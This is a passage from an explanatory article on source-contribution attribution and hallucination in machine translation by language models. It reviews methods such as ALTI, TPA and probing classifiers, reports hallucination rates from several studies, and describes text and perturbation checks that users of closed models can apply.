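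The method also needs a lot of memory. Zaranis and colleagues used three RTX A6000 graphics cards and still had to exclude cases in which the prompt and translation together exceeded 400 tokens. ALTI compares a vector for every pair of positions, so 400 tokens require about 80,000 vectors per layer, compared with about 760 per decoder layer in the earlier encoder-decoder example. Each vector in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 components, so at two bytes per component, the vectors take up about 0.7 GB per layer. With 4,000 tokens, they would take up about 66 GB per layer. An implementation can save memory by processing the vectors in batches, but computation still grows with the square of the length.

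### Related tests of context use

The same idea applies to question answering, where a model should base its answer on retrieved documents. *TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) divides the probability of each generated token among seven sources, including the question, the documents, the earlier output and the feed-forward blocks. It computes the token's probability from the model's internal vector before and after each component, and credits the component with the difference. These amounts add up exactly to the final probability. However, the method uses attention weights to divide the credit for attention among tokens, so it has the same weaknesses as those weights.

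Lu and colleagues averaged the contributions for each part of speech and trained a classifier on the averages. On one standard dataset, it detected unsupported answers with AUCs between 0.79 and 0.91 for five models. A low contribution from the documents to nouns was one of the main warning signs in the Llama 2 and Mistral models, which supports the idea behind source contribution. Other signs did not carry over between models. A high contribution from the final layer normalization to numerals suggested a hallucination in Llama 2 7B but a correct answer in the 13B version, so a detector of this kind must be trained separately for each model. Extracting the contributions took about 20 seconds per answer.

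Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained small classifiers to predict from a model's internal vectors whether its answer came from the prompt or from memory. The best reached an F1 of 0.96, compared with at most 0.68 for classifiers given only the text. Using the wrong source raised error rates by up to 70%, but answers from the right source could still be wrong. Similarly, a mistranslation can have a high source contribution.

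*Exposing the Cracks* (2025) found that language models translating idioms shifted their attention from the idiom in the source to a retrieved explanation of it, even when the explanation was deliberately wrong. Attention alone doesn't show that the explanation caused translation errors. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) tested for causal effects by forcing individual attention heads to attend to a relevant context word and checking whether the model then preferred the correct translation. How much a head normally attended to such words did not necessarily predict the effect. Testing every head takes a lot of computation, but using gradients to select the promising ones reduced it by more than 96%.

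### How language models hallucinate when translating

A language model can translate a sentence's meaning faithfully and still fail to follow the instruction. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, a study from Alibaba, therefore distinguish between detachment from the instruction and detachment from the source. The last column below contains predictions based on the results for encoder-decoder networks, not measurements.

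| Detached from | Failure | Example | Likely source contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Untranslated text | An English paraphrase instead of Chinese | High |
| Instruction | Wrong language | Spanish instead of Portuguese | Normal |
| Source | Added content | "I got a box" becomes "I bought a box on Tmall", a Chinese shopping site | Normal on average, perhaps low for the added words |
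| Source | Repetition | One character from a station's name, repeated endlessly | Low once the repetition starts |

*Translation Heads* (2026) offers some support for this distinction from the models' internals. Across 20 translation directions, separate sets of attention heads handled the target language and the meaning, and together they made up only about 1% of all heads. Disabling the language heads left the models unable to write in the target language.

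Hallucinations are rare in well-resourced languages. Wu and colleagues had four commercial models translate about 4 million English texts into 11 languages. Language models flagged suspicious outputs, and linguists confirmed 5,435 hallucinations among about 16 million translations, or 0.03%. The rate was highest for texts under 50 characters, at about 0.24%, lowest for texts of 100 to 499 characters, and higher again for longer texts. Because the filters used by Zaranis and colleagues also removed translations of ten tokens or fewer, they excluded many of the texts most likely to cause hallucinations.

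Wu and colleagues then tested 17 models on the source texts of the confirmed hallucinations and found hallucination rates from 33% to 84%. Every source text had already caused at least one model to fail, so these are not ordinary error rates. Two of the three models with the lowest rates, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were also among the three judges, which may have lowered their rates.

The counts of wrong-language output may also be too high. Wu and colleagues give the example of a line about small arms with two dates, which they classify as Chinese instead of Japanese, although the same characters are correct Japanese too. Very short texts can easily look identical in two languages, which may explain part of their high hallucination rate.

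*Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* reports hallucination rates for a language model, ALMA-7B-R, and an encoder-decoder network, NLLB with 3.3 billion parameters. On nearly half a million English news sentences translated into each of five languages, the average rate was 0.127% for ALMA and 1.743% for NLLB. Most of this gap comes from translation into Chinese, without which the rates are about 0.04% and 0.15%. Depending on the language, between 58% and 86% of ALMA's hallucinations were repetitions. A sentence that caused a hallucination in one language rarely did so in another.

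Models do far worse on languages with very little training data. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) found that hallucinations were common in translations from Dinka and Kanuri into English. In many cases, a model hallucinated its translations of an entire set of medical conversations. Some outputs were unrelated to the source, and a few elaborated on a single word from it. In *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) also found that most of the 15 systems they tested produced weak translations for languages such as Tamil and Khmer.

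Small additions are harder to find than complete failures. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* describes a commercial system that turned a sentence about "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" into a Dutch sentence about North Korea's programme. But additions can also help, as when an Italian translation expanded "Al's was around the corner" to say that Al's shop was around the corner. Both additions might have a low source contribution, and only a reader who knows the context can tell whether the extra words are justified.

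### Checking a closed model

All these attribution methods need access to the model's internal vectors, so Guerreiro and colleagues could not measure source contribution in ChatGPT. Users of today's closed models cannot measure it either, but they can still check the text and see how the output changes when they change the request.

The first step is to apply simple rules, which can catch output in the wrong language, copies of the source or of an example, repeated phrases, refusals and introductions such as "Certainly!". Qian and Scherrer used a rule-based check, followed by manual inspection, to choose whichever of three prompts gave the cleanest output. Choosing a prompt this way prevents some failures instead of only detecting them.

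*Fabricator or dynamic translator?* uses a word aligner to detect added content, flagging two or more consecutive words in the translation that have no counterpart in the source. On a public dataset with 54 cases of added content, mostly refusals and explanations, it detected all of them with 89% precision. It detected 17 of 22 small additions in Italian but raised 59 false alarms, mostly because of alignment errors and legitimate differences in wording.

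Sentence-similarity models and language-model judges can catch larger changes in meaning, but *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) warns that judges don't reliably base their verdicts on the source. A user can test a judge by pairing good translations with the wrong sources, as Obeysekara and Jayatilleke did to test their detector.

Changing the request gives more direct evidence about source use:

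| Change | Result that suggests the content did not come from the source |
|---|---|
| Remove the example translations | The suspicious content disappears |
| Replace the source with an unrelated sentence | The same content appears again |
| Delete the source phrase that should have produced the content | The content stays in the translation |

Closed models can give different answers to the same request, so the user should first repeat the original request several times to see how much the translation varies when nothing has changed. As with any method that removes or replaces the source, the results are not shares that add up to 1, and an odd input can change the output for reasons unrelated to how much the model relies on the source.

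If the service returns token probabilities, the user can also compute Seq-Logprob. Otherwise, the user can compute the contrastive log-probability of the closed model's output with an open translation model. A phrase with a value near zero is worth checking, but the value doesn't show how the closed model produced the phrase.
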